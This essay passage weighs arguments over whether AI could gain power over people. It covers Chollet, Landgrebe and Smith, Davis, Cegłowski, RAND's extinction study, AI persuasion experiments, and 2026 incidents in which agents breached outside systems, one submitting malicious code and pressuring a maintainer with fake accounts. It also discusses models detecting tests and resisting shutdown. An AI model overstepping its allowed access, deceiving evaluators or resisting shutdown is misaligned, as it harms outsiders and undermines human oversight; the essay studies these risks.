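In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (November 2017), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google and later the creator of the ARC tests, argued that intelligence cannot exist apart from a body, an upbringing and a culture. He held that a gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and few intellectual challenges, and would have achieved little by modern standards. In his view, most human intelligence is in books, tools and institutions, so "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck". Yudkowsky quoted most of the essay's main claims in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website.

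Chollet inferred that a superhuman brain placed in the modern world would probably do no better than a smart person. He reasoned that if raw intelligence conferred power, the people with the highest IQs would already be running the world. He also expected any system that improves itself to meet bottlenecks and opposition, and to progress at a roughly steady rate. His example was science, which he said had not sped up between 1900 and 2000 despite having far more researchers.

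Yudkowsky agreed that a mind needs some experience, but not that it needs a lot, and he illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession. Someone who knows nothing about a coin and has seen M heads and N tails should expect heads next with probability (M + 1) / (M + N + 2). This gives 1/2 before the first toss and 5/6 after four heads in a row. If the coin lands heads 73 percent of the time, the rule's estimate gets close to that figure within a couple of hundred tosses, and the rule works just as well for a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time. A general learner therefore starts out behind a specialist but catches up quickly in a world with regular patterns.

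He also thought that differences between people were a poor guide to what larger differences could do. The smartest chimpanzee is not much more powerful than other chimpanzees, but the larger difference between chimpanzees and humans allowed humans to go to the Moon. Greater numbers don't always win either. Kasparov once won a game of chess against thousands of people who discussed their moves online with the help of four chess masters.

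Yudkowsky's favorite example was AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself. This is weaker evidence than he supposed, because nobody has exact rules for how a society works that would let a program practice running one.

Language models have since learned much of what Chollet said lay outside the brain, and as agents they use many of the same tools as people. So civilization's store of knowledge no longer gives people much of an advantage over machines, except for the part nobody has written down. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that an economy runs on scattered knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle or which ship is half empty, and that no central planner could collect it all. An isolated AI would lack this knowledge too, but people would tell a widely used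 one a good deal of it when they asked for help with their work.

### Why better measurements gain so little

Chaos limits how far ahead a forecast can reach, and neither more data nor faster thinking removes that limit. Suppose a forecaster measures a temperature with an error of 0.001 degrees, the error doubles at every step, and the forecast becomes useless once the error exceeds 1 degree. After ten steps the error is 0.001 × 2^10, or 1.024 degrees, so the forecast lasts about ten steps. The table shows how much longer it would last with better instruments.

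| Error at the start (degrees) | Improvement in measurement | Steps before the forecast is useless |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | None | 10 |
| 0.000001 | A thousandfold | 20 |
| 0.000000001 | A millionfold | 30 |

Reducing the starting error a thousandfold adds only ten useful steps, because ten doublings multiply any error by about a thousand. The number of useful steps is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the largest tolerable error to the starting error. Lawrence's remark that reducing uncertainty takes exponentially more computation applies well to systems whose errors double at each step.

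But a short forecast is often enough for someone who can keep measuring. If the forecaster takes a new measurement every five steps, the error never exceeds 0.001 × 2^5, or 0.032 degrees. A ship's captain crossing an ocean does much the same by checking the weather each day and changing course. Chaos is therefore a much bigger obstacle to long, fixed plans than to an agent that observes and corrects itself often, which fast machines do well.

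Weather is also the best-known chaotic system, and learned models now predict it very well. *Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on 39 years of weather records. GraphCast produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and was more accurate than the leading conventional system on 90 percent of 1,380 measures. Because weather is chaotic, day-to-day forecasts of any kind are still of little use beyond about two weeks.

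### Landgrebe and Smith's proof of impossibility

The most ambitious argument from complexity comes from Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), argued that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is mathematically impossible. By AGI they meant AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, or that copes with the human world about as well as people do. In simplified form, the argument runs:

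1. The only way to build an AGI is to create a software emulation of the human brain and nervous system.
2. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behavior.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.
5. So AGI is impossible.

They defined a complex system as one that has a steady supply of energy, changes its own parts and boundaries, depends on its context and behaves chaotically. They compared AGI to a perpetual motion machine and claimed that machines would never match even crows in general intelligence. Since a takeover would require AGI, they told readers to relax.

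The comparison with perpetual motion is misleading because intelligent physical systems are common, whereas nobody has seen a perpetual motion machine. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the brain obeys the laws of physics. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objected that they had shown only a practical impossibility with current mathematics, not a logical one.

Their weakest premise is that AGI requires an emulation of the brain. Language models do not emulate any particular brain, and training them did not require anyone to write down equations for human thought. In a review of the book, the philosopher Simon (2023) distinguished copying one system from building another of the same type. No model can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but meteorologists can simulate storms that behave like hurricanes. Similarly, an AGI would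 have to be intelligent, but it would not have to duplicate any particular person.

Landgrebe and Smith also made a prediction that is easier to check. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they named three "insurmountable hurdles" to training a machine to converse convincingly: no known type of mathematical model fits human dialogue, dialogue varies too much for any amount of data to be sufficient, and what people leave unsaid cannot be fully recovered from what they say. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had people hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Landgrebe and Smith had set a higher standard than a short test. They required conversation on open-ended subjects without special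 effort from the human, which many people now have with chatbots every day.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restated their case in October in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, with an emphasis on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over many parallel histories. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across all possible players grows by 5 percent a round. But a single player's wins and losses roughly balance over time, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5 percent a round. After 100 rounds, a player who started with $100 and won half the time would have about 52 cents, while the average across all possible players would be about $13,000.

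Anyone who knows the rules can calculate all this, so being non-ergodic does not by itself make a process impossible to model. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is much simpler than a real complex system. Their argument depends on the further claim that the real world keeps changing, so the situations in which a model is used never come from the same distribution as its training data. They write that good results in training therefore do not guarantee good results later.

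That is correct, but people have no such guarantee either, since they also learn from the past. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, an ability they call intelligence. Simon had already identified the problem with this answer. People do not cope perfectly with hurricanes or stock market crashes, and their best tools for hurricanes are imperfect computer models. Either imperfect models are enough for both people and machines to cope, or they are enough for neither.

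Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the evidence that machines have become generally capable. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming ability. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59 percent of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the official solutions, which suggests that their training data included those solutions. Leading models scored above 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified but only about 23 percent on a harder replacement built to prevent such leaks.

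This complaint is fair, because leaked answers inflate scores. But some of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which makes models look worse than they are. Landgrebe and Smith admit that defects in benchmarks do not prove their thesis, and that models continue to improve on tests designed to resist contamination. They still predict that machines will be unable to cope with sequences of words or symbols absent from their training. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released six weeks after their paper, was such a sequence, since it did not yet exist and so could not have been leaked into the training data.

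Smith told the university's news service in 2022 that machine learning could not discover the rules of every activity in an open environment (*New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world*). The ARC-AGI-3 games cannot settle this, because they are closed environments.

### Forecasting contests

Questions about elections, wars and markets come closer to an open world, because nobody can list everything that might affect the answer. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares the probabilities that people and AI systems give to such events before they happen, so neither can have seen the answers. In the spring of 2025, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots by 20 points per question. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, this means that the professionals typically gave what happened a probability about 22 percent higher than the bots did. *FutureEval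 Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports that on questions from May to August 2026, ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points, a statistical tie that amounts to a difference in probability of about a quarter of 1 percent.

AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, a contest open to people and machines. The news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that no AI had won it before.

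The bots closed the gap without running experiments, by making better use of information that other people had gathered. It is unclear whether they will beat the best people by a wide margin. If chance and chaos cause most of the remaining error, there may be little room for anyone to improve. But a bot can answer thousands of questions in the time a professional spends on one, and can revise every answer as soon as the news changes.

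An AI system could be dangerous without predicting perfectly. It competes with people, who face the same chaos and wait for the same experiments, so it only needs to predict better than they do. A small advantage adds up if the system can use it often. Someone with a 51 percent chance of winning each even-money bet has about a 73 percent chance of being ahead after 1,000 bets, and about a 98 percent chance after 10,000. Traders and insurers make their living this way, though they can't foresee any particular price or accident.

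The same advantage helps very little in a single bet, which this person would lose 49 percent of the time. An AI system that had only one chance to take power would need much more than a slight lead in forecasting. A slight lead might be enough for a system that could gain influence through thousands of small, ordinary decisions.

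## Human resistance and the gap between intelligence and power

Even if an AI system forecast events better than people do, it would still have to deal with people who did not want it in charge. Some skeptics have argued that people could stop even a machine far more intelligent than anyone alive, because intelligence is not the same as power.

### The elephant and the mouse

Ernest Davis, who later wrote *Rebooting AI* with Gary Marcus, reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014). He called its survey of the possible routes to superintelligence the best he had seen, but found serious flaws in its account of the dangers. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power. Davis replied that brains had grown much more than that before humans appeared, with no such effect. Bostrom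 also expected the relation between a superintelligence and people to be like that between people and mice, to which Davis responded, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?"

Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. For most of animal evolution, large increases in brain size brought little extra power.
2. One later increase, in humans, brought a great deal.
3. So intelligence does not turn into power at any fixed rate.
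4. So the next increase, from humans to a superintelligence, might bring little.

The third step is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the human case as a general rule. The elephant is a poor illustration, though, because its brain weighs about three times as much as a person's, but brain size is not the same as intelligence. Humans became dominant because they could pass knowledge from one generation to the next and turn it into tools and organizations.

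This explanation supports both sides. A machine trained on human writing starts with much of the knowledge people have accumulated, so it is already past the point where intelligence began to bring much more power. But people are past that point too, and the jump in power that came when knowledge began to accumulate may not be repeated above the human level. This is the best argument for Davis's doubt, and nobody has good evidence against it. However, it shows only that a superintelligence might gain little extra power, not how likely that is.

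The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that differences between animals are a poor guide to machines. Electronic hardware could in principle run at least a million times faster than a brain, a far larger difference than any between an elephant and a mouse. At that speed, a machine would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour.

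Davis had already dismissed speed on the grounds that it only saves time, since a machine that is ten times slower can do the same work by taking ten times as long. This is true of a fixed problem such as proving a theorem, but not of a contest. If an attacker needs one day to find a flaw in a computer network and the defenders need ten, the attacker can exploit it before they find it. However, MIRI's millionfold speedup is only a physical possibility, and no existing system comes near it. MIRI also conceded that a machine that needed a new particle accelerator would have to wait for someone to build one, which would make the machine easier to monitor.

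Davis also complained that Bostrom made a superintelligence nearly omnipotent, able to "easily resist and outsmart the united efforts of eight billion people". MIRI answered that Bostrom had claimed no such thing, and that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being omnipotent. United resistance is also doubtful, since eight billion people have never united against anything. An AI system that could give one government or company an edge over its rivals might find allies, as the Spanish conquerors did in America. To gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, the system would need a large enough lead only over the opposition that actually formed, which would probably be much smaller than all of humanity.

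### The off switch

Davis thought a few precautions would keep people in control. He argued that conventional programs that people understand well should run the power grid and the nuclear weapons, and that any machine that might try to preserve itself should have an off switch it cannot block. He considered such a switch very easy to arrange, because people would be building the machine. A device hidden inside the machine could respond to a signal by cutting the power or, more dramatically, setting off a small grenade.

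Switching off an AI would work well for a robot in a known place, but less well for software, which can keep running on other computers after one is destroyed. The people in charge of the switch also have to notice that something is wrong, agree to act and accept the consequences. If hospitals and banks depended on the system, turning it off would do serious harm. The people deciding might also be relying on information from the system itself about what had happened.

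MIRI argued that a capable system might also resist being shut down, even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself, because staying on, like acquiring resources, helps with almost any goal. Off switches therefore need to be combined with work on corrigibility, which means getting a system to accept correction.

Davis acknowledged that something can always go wrong, and that a foolish or malicious person might create a superintelligence with control of its own off switch. He had no objection to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence, and added that fortunately they would not need to affect any research in the foreseeable future. So although his review is mostly about power, he was calm partly because he believed capable machines were a long way off.

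### Two cats and the Emu War

In 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski used three stories about animals to make a similar case in *The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a talk to other developers in Zagreb.

In the first argument, the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralyzed, wants to put his cat into a carrier. He could spend his whole career studying cat behavior, and the cat would still stay out if it wanted to. Similarly, an AI on a server would have no body, so it would have to talk people into doing things. The argument has two premises: a mind without a body can act only by influencing others, and being far more intelligent than someone does not give it the ability to influence them.

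The second premise is true of cats because they do not understand sentences, money or threats. People understand all three, and a machine without hands can pay them to act for it. MIRI made this point in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, which suggests that an AI that needed to catch a cat could hire someone on TaskRabbit. Cegłowski also doubted that a vastly more intelligent being could think like a human, any more than people can think like a cat. That may be true of a mind that develops in isolation, but today's models are trained on human writing.

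Cegłowski then replaced Hawking with Einstein, whom he described as burly. Einstein would have to use brute force, and the cat "could do pretty well for itself" in that kind of fight. So even an AI with a body might struggle to make people obey. This is a fair account of a one-minute scuffle without tools. MIRI replied that someone with more time could train the cat with rewards, and ordinary owners get cats into carriers every day with food or a towel. Cats win some of the scuffles, but people still decide where cats live and whether they breed, and strategic danger is about that kind of control.

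The third story is the best, because it involves groups, weapons and several weeks of effort. In 1932 the Australian army sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus that were damaging wheat farms. The birds scattered and most of them got away. The argument is that a less intelligent population can defeat a more intelligent one by being mobile and spread out. That is sometimes true. Guerrilla fighters have held off much better-equipped armies in the same way, although those armies were no more intelligent than the guerrillas.

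But the Australian army's effort against the emus was tiny, with a handful of soldiers and two machine guns. When the authorities offered a bounty instead, hunters claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934. MIRI drew the general lesson that repeated encounters favor the side that adapts, as people did against rats by moving from clubs and cats to traps, poison and birth control. The rat example is less one-sided than MIRI suggested, since a numerous, hidden and fast-breeding opponent is extremely hard to exterminate, and rats still live in nearly every large city. Rats and emus show that a weaker party can survive, but that is much less than keeping control, since neither animal has any say in how people run cities or where they grow wheat.

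One of Cegłowski's other arguments, which depended less on resistance, used the television comedy *Gilligan's Island*, in which a brilliant professor stranded with a few other people can make a radio out of coconuts but cannot build a boat. He concluded, as Chollet did a year later, that ability belongs to a civilization more than to a single mind. MIRI answered that a rack of servers would be more like several villages of Einsteins, in which everyone learns a new skill as soon as one of them does.

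He also mentioned a former roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who spent his time playing *World of Warcraft*. He suggested that if intelligence does not make people ambitious, it might not make machines ambitious either. MIRI agreed that people do not pursue their goals without limit, and took this as a reason to design AI systems for limited tasks. It doubted that companies would do so unprompted, because a system that solves more problems makes more money. This dispute is about ambition rather than power, since an unambitious superintelligence would be harmless even if nobody could resist it.

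### Too many people in too many places

Like the emus, people are numerous and widely spread. RAND, which had once hired Dreyfus to evaluate AI, tested how much this protects them. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team of three, skeptics by their own account, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". They set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could.

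| Threat | Main obstacle | Could it cause extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads could not reach everyone, or ruin all farmland | Probably not |
| Engineered pandemic | Some communities would isolate themselves | Plausibly, if the AI could also reach those communities |
| Ordinary climate change | People could move, if necessary to the poles | No |
| Deliberate release of much stronger greenhouse gases | The AI would have to hide production on a huge scale | Yes, if it succeeded |

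Extinction is so difficult because even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thought a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. However, The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* notes that the full RAND report treated the greenhouse gases as a possible counterexample to the hypothesis.

Vermeer's team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt it as a goal, gain control of key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep itself running after society collapsed. Vermeer considered this immensely challenging and thought it could not happen by accident, but he also found it plausible that someone would create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

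The study gives some reassurance about sudden extinction but very little about losing control, because the team excluded global catastrophe and the collapse of society. An AI that killed all but a few hundred thousand people would not meet the study's standard for extinction. An AI whose only goal was to rule would not need the first condition or the last, since it could keep people alive to do the work. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, added in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI already in control would have no need to hurry.

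Being spread out protects people much better from a single attack than from governments, which rule nearly all of the world's eight billion people wherever they live.

### How well AI persuades people

Hawking's cat and Vermeer's third condition both depend on whether a machine can get people to do what it wants by talking to them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in four experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted in writing with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. They were not told which they were talking to. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion compared with a chat about something unrelated.

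| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions in which they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still lost to it.

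In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It answered almost immediately with nearly 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted very well how persuasive it was, and accurate claims worked no better than inaccurate ones. Participants could barely tell when a partner's claims were wrong. The AI's advantage falls far short of the uncanny insight into people that some takeover stories assume,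 but people cannot acquire it by practicing.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinions was no longer detectable, and neither was the effect of AI or human persuaders on donations.

A second study tested whether a chatbot can change people's views when a political topic comes up during everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday purposes. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

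Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a specific proposal by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, although a broader measure of opinion showed a small effect. The one open conversation moved support by 21 points, but Velez and colleagues measured that shift immediately, so some of the difference would probably have disappeared within months.

The covert method failed partly because the chatbot had few chances to argue. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the users it was supposed to influence never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added features that steered people toward economic topics. But users whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances did not change their minds any more than the others. Users of the covert chatbot were also more likely to find it biased and less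 willing to keep using it.

These results support the power version on one point, which is that secretly changing what a whole population thinks is difficult. Velez and colleagues noted that trying harder would make the attempt easier to detect, but they also warned that even a small effect could decide a close election.

However, an AI seeking power might not need to move public opinion. It could try to persuade the few people who control something it needs. An engineer who works with an AI agent all day talks to it about the systems it might try to access, so the agent would have many opportunities. Nobody has tested how often people in such jobs would give in, and giving up £1 or revising an opinion on a policy is much easier than breaking a rule at work.

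People can refuse to act on an argument even if they can't refute it, and Cegłowski recommended this in his talk. He said that if strangers in matching robes made an airtight case for joining their movement, a sensible person would decline because of the robes. Institutions do the same when they forbid staff to share a password for any reason, or require two people to approve a payment. If an AI has a 10 percent chance of persuading each of two employees, it has a 1 percent chance of persuading both if they decide independently, but a higher chance if both ask the same AI for advice.

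### What agents did in 2026

Some AI agents acted against outsiders' interests in 2026 without persuading anyone first. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

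In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit such work were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 attempts. In one case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, uninvolved person, the model attacked just as often.

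Newer Claude models behaved better when the institute tested them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or the models may have detected that they were being tested. The second explanation would make human resistance harder, because tests would reveal the least about the systems best at detecting them.

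Anthropic has described four other cases in which its models got into outside organizations' computers without permission. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it said that a testing partner had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the open internet. One case happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search had missed a set of records. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

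As far as anyone knows, none of these agents was trying to take over anything. They were carrying out tasks that people had set and went beyond what those people intended, so the incidents are weak evidence about what a system seeking power would do. They are better evidence about the people who would have to stop one. An off switch is useful only to someone who knows there is a reason to press it, and in the Australian case and the January case, people took months to learn that there was.

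People did respond once they knew. The institute no longer turns on internet access by default in its cyber tests. At the end of September, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, where METR's president, Chris Painter, testified about the incidents. MIRI's remark that repeated encounters favor the side that adapts also applies to people, provided they can recover from the early encounters.

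### Low risk because of limited ability

METR has also assessed how dangerous the models of 2026 were. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* on its own systems raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

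Nikola Jurkovic, Tim Hua and Beth Barnes examined that estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models' behavior. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block the review's publication but removed nothing from it.

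This reasoning falls under the capability version of the argument. METR's reviewers did not think the safeguards around Anthropic's models were strong enough to be the main reason for calling the risk low. They reviewed one company's precautions, so their review does not establish how well governments and the public could resist a system that got past those precautions.

The limits on capability were already hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do. METR judged that the model probably could not complete advanced research projects lasting several weeks reliably and entirely on its own. The model still sometimes misread detailed instructions and prioritized poorly. By November, METR was more concerned. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*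 (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

Safety that depends on what models cannot do will weaken as they improve, even if nobody makes a mistake or decides to take a risk. One limitation listed in Anthropic's report is that dangerous abilities might change suddenly as models get larger. To keep the risk low, people would have to replace the lost protection with safeguards such as monitoring that catches a breach in hours instead of months, or approvals that no single system can influence. Nobody can tell from the record so far whether these would be enough, because people have contained only systems that were not trying to take power and probably could not have kept it.

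## War, nuclear forces and unreliable software

A machine's limits protect people only if nobody puts it in charge of something it cannot handle. In the 1980s, several computer scientists feared that governments were about to put computers in charge of nuclear weapons. Like the skeptics about AI, they thought the real world was too unpredictable for a computer to master, but they concluded that this made military automation dangerous.

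### Parnas and missile defense

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative, nicknamed Star Wars, was supposed to shoot them down in flight. The software would have little time to detect an attack, predict each missile's path, tell warheads from decoys, assign targets to weapons and check which shots had worked. According to the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), a report by the program's computing panel, a missile's engines burn for several minutes, its warheads coast for another 20 to 30, and the defense may then have 40 seconds left to stop them.

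David Parnas, a software engineer with years of experience on defense projects, including military aircraft, resigned from that panel in June 1985. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas 1985) contains the eight essays he sent with his resignation. He said his objections were purely technical.

Parnas began with the difference between software and older kinds of engineering. In an amplifier, a small change in the signal produces a small change in the output, so engineers can test a few cases and trust the ones in between. A program can go from right to wrong because a single value changed by one. It also has too many states to test. A program with only 100 yes-or-no values has 2^100 states, and checking them all at a billion a second would take 40 trillion years. In practice, programmers rely on trial and error, and companies release a program once new errors turn up slowly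 enough.

Missile defense ruled out trial and error. Parnas listed six features of the planned system and drew a consequence from each:

| Feature | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The enemy's missiles and decoys are unknown and may change on the day of battle | The program has to make assumptions about its targets, and a wrong one could be fatal |
| The attack will destroy unpredictable parts of the network | Programs cope with broken parts only when failures are rare, independent and familiar |
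| Nobody can test the system in realistic conditions | No informed person would have much faith in it |
| The war will be too short for people to step in | Nobody can fix errors while the system is in use |
| Calculations have firm deadlines but an unpredictable workload | Programmers cannot plan for the worst case |
| Many sensors and weapons each have their own changing software | Difficulties grow with the size of the system and the number of connections |

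The Navy used to fly programmers to its ships by helicopter to repair software. Parnas thought software became reliable only through such repairs, which nobody could make in the middle of a nuclear war. The missile defense might still work the first time, but people would never have good reason to expect it to.

Parnas did not expect AI to help. Programmers built the expert systems of the time by collecting rules from human specialists and adding another rule whenever the program failed, until nobody could predict what it would do. Some tasks had no specialists to ask, since no person could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. He also did not expect mathematical proofs of correctness to help. The only programs he had seen proved correct were under 500 lines long, and a proof needs an exact statement of what the program should do, which nobody could write for an unknown attack.

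In *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft reply, John McCarthy disagreed about proofs, writing that "no law of computer science" prevented people from verifying even the most complex programs. Later work partly supports him on program size. By 2009 researchers had proved the correctness of an operating system's core, which had about 8,700 lines of code. But that proof relied on an exact description of what the core was supposed to do, and nobody can describe a future enemy's decoys that exactly. Learned models do not need rules from specialists, but they would have to train on war games instead of real nuclear wars, as Wiener had warned.

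The Eastport Study Group, the panel Parnas had left, also disagreed with him. It judged the software feasible with technology "that could be developed within the next several years", though it called battle management the program's most important problem. It recommended giving up tight central coordination. If each group of sensors and weapons operated mostly on its own, engineers could test a small part and infer how the whole would perform. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of size, but it would not help if every group misidentified an enemy decoy in the same way, much as Waymo's cars all misread construction zones.

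The panel also set a lower standard than Reagan did. It did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, but thought they would be useful if they made Soviet planners less sure of success. If the defense stopped 95 percent of 5,000 warheads, the remaining 250 could destroy every large American city, but the attacker could not know in advance which targets they would hit.

Nobody tested either view, because the United States never built the full system. Lin (1985) had also warned in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* that reliable software for the system might be impossible. Smaller defenses, such as Israel's Iron Dome, have worked well against rockets, but their engineers have had thousands of real interceptions to learn from.

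### Correct programs and wrong models

On October 5, 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Officers doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had detected the rising moon. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist at Xerox, explained why a proof that the warning program was correct would probably not have prevented the mistake. He is not the Barry Smith who argued that AGI is impossible.

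Programmers build software around a model, a simplified description of the part of the world the software deals with. Some traffic lights, for example, sense waiting cars with metal detectors, and a cyclist may wait a long time because a bicycle contains too little metal. The programmers write both the program and a specification of what it should do in the model's terms. A proof of correctness shows that the program satisfies the specification. If the designers forgot to include the moon in the model, neither the proof nor the specification can reveal the omission.

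People also forget to specify things they want. Smith imagined a program that finds two numbers that multiply to a given number. The programmer proves that it works, enters 14 and gets 1 and 14. If the programmer rules out 1, the answer may be −1 and −14, which also satisfies the specification.

Like a proof, a simulated war relies on a model that may leave things out. People discover these omissions by using the model in the real world, which is safe only if they can recover from its errors.

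Landgrebe and Barry Smith later used a similar premise, that no model captures a complex system, to reassure readers. Brian Smith was worried because he expected governments to use the machines anyway. He argued that an officer with seconds to decide whether to launch missiles also relies on a partial model, so replacing the computer with a person would not be enough. He suggested that treaties should slow the weapons down.

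If people connect a warning computer to nuclear missiles, it could start a nuclear war without having general intelligence. This is a serious problem for the argument that incapable machines pose no strategic danger. The computer could irreversibly shift power between countries, even though it would gain none for itself.

### Decisions too fast for people to correct

In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced its Strategic Computing Plan. It proposed self-driving vehicles for the Army, a computerized assistant for Air Force pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. DARPA requested $600 million over five years, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes the program as a ten-year, billion-dollar effort. DARPA also expected that a defense against nuclear missiles would have to rely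 almost completely on automated systems.

Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, criticized the plan in an assessment that Computers and People (1985) reprinted. They summarized DARPA's reasoning as follows:

1. Battles are getting faster, so commanders need computers.
2. Current computers cannot handle surprises, so commanders have to rely on people.
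3. People cannot keep up without computers, so commanders need much better computers.

The three critics replied that there might be no reliable way for either computers or people to make such decisions in the time available. They quoted an April 1984 Senate hearing at which officials admitted that hitting Soviet missiles soon after launch might require a computer to make the decision. Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, answered, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden said this had convinced him he did not want Cooper running the program.

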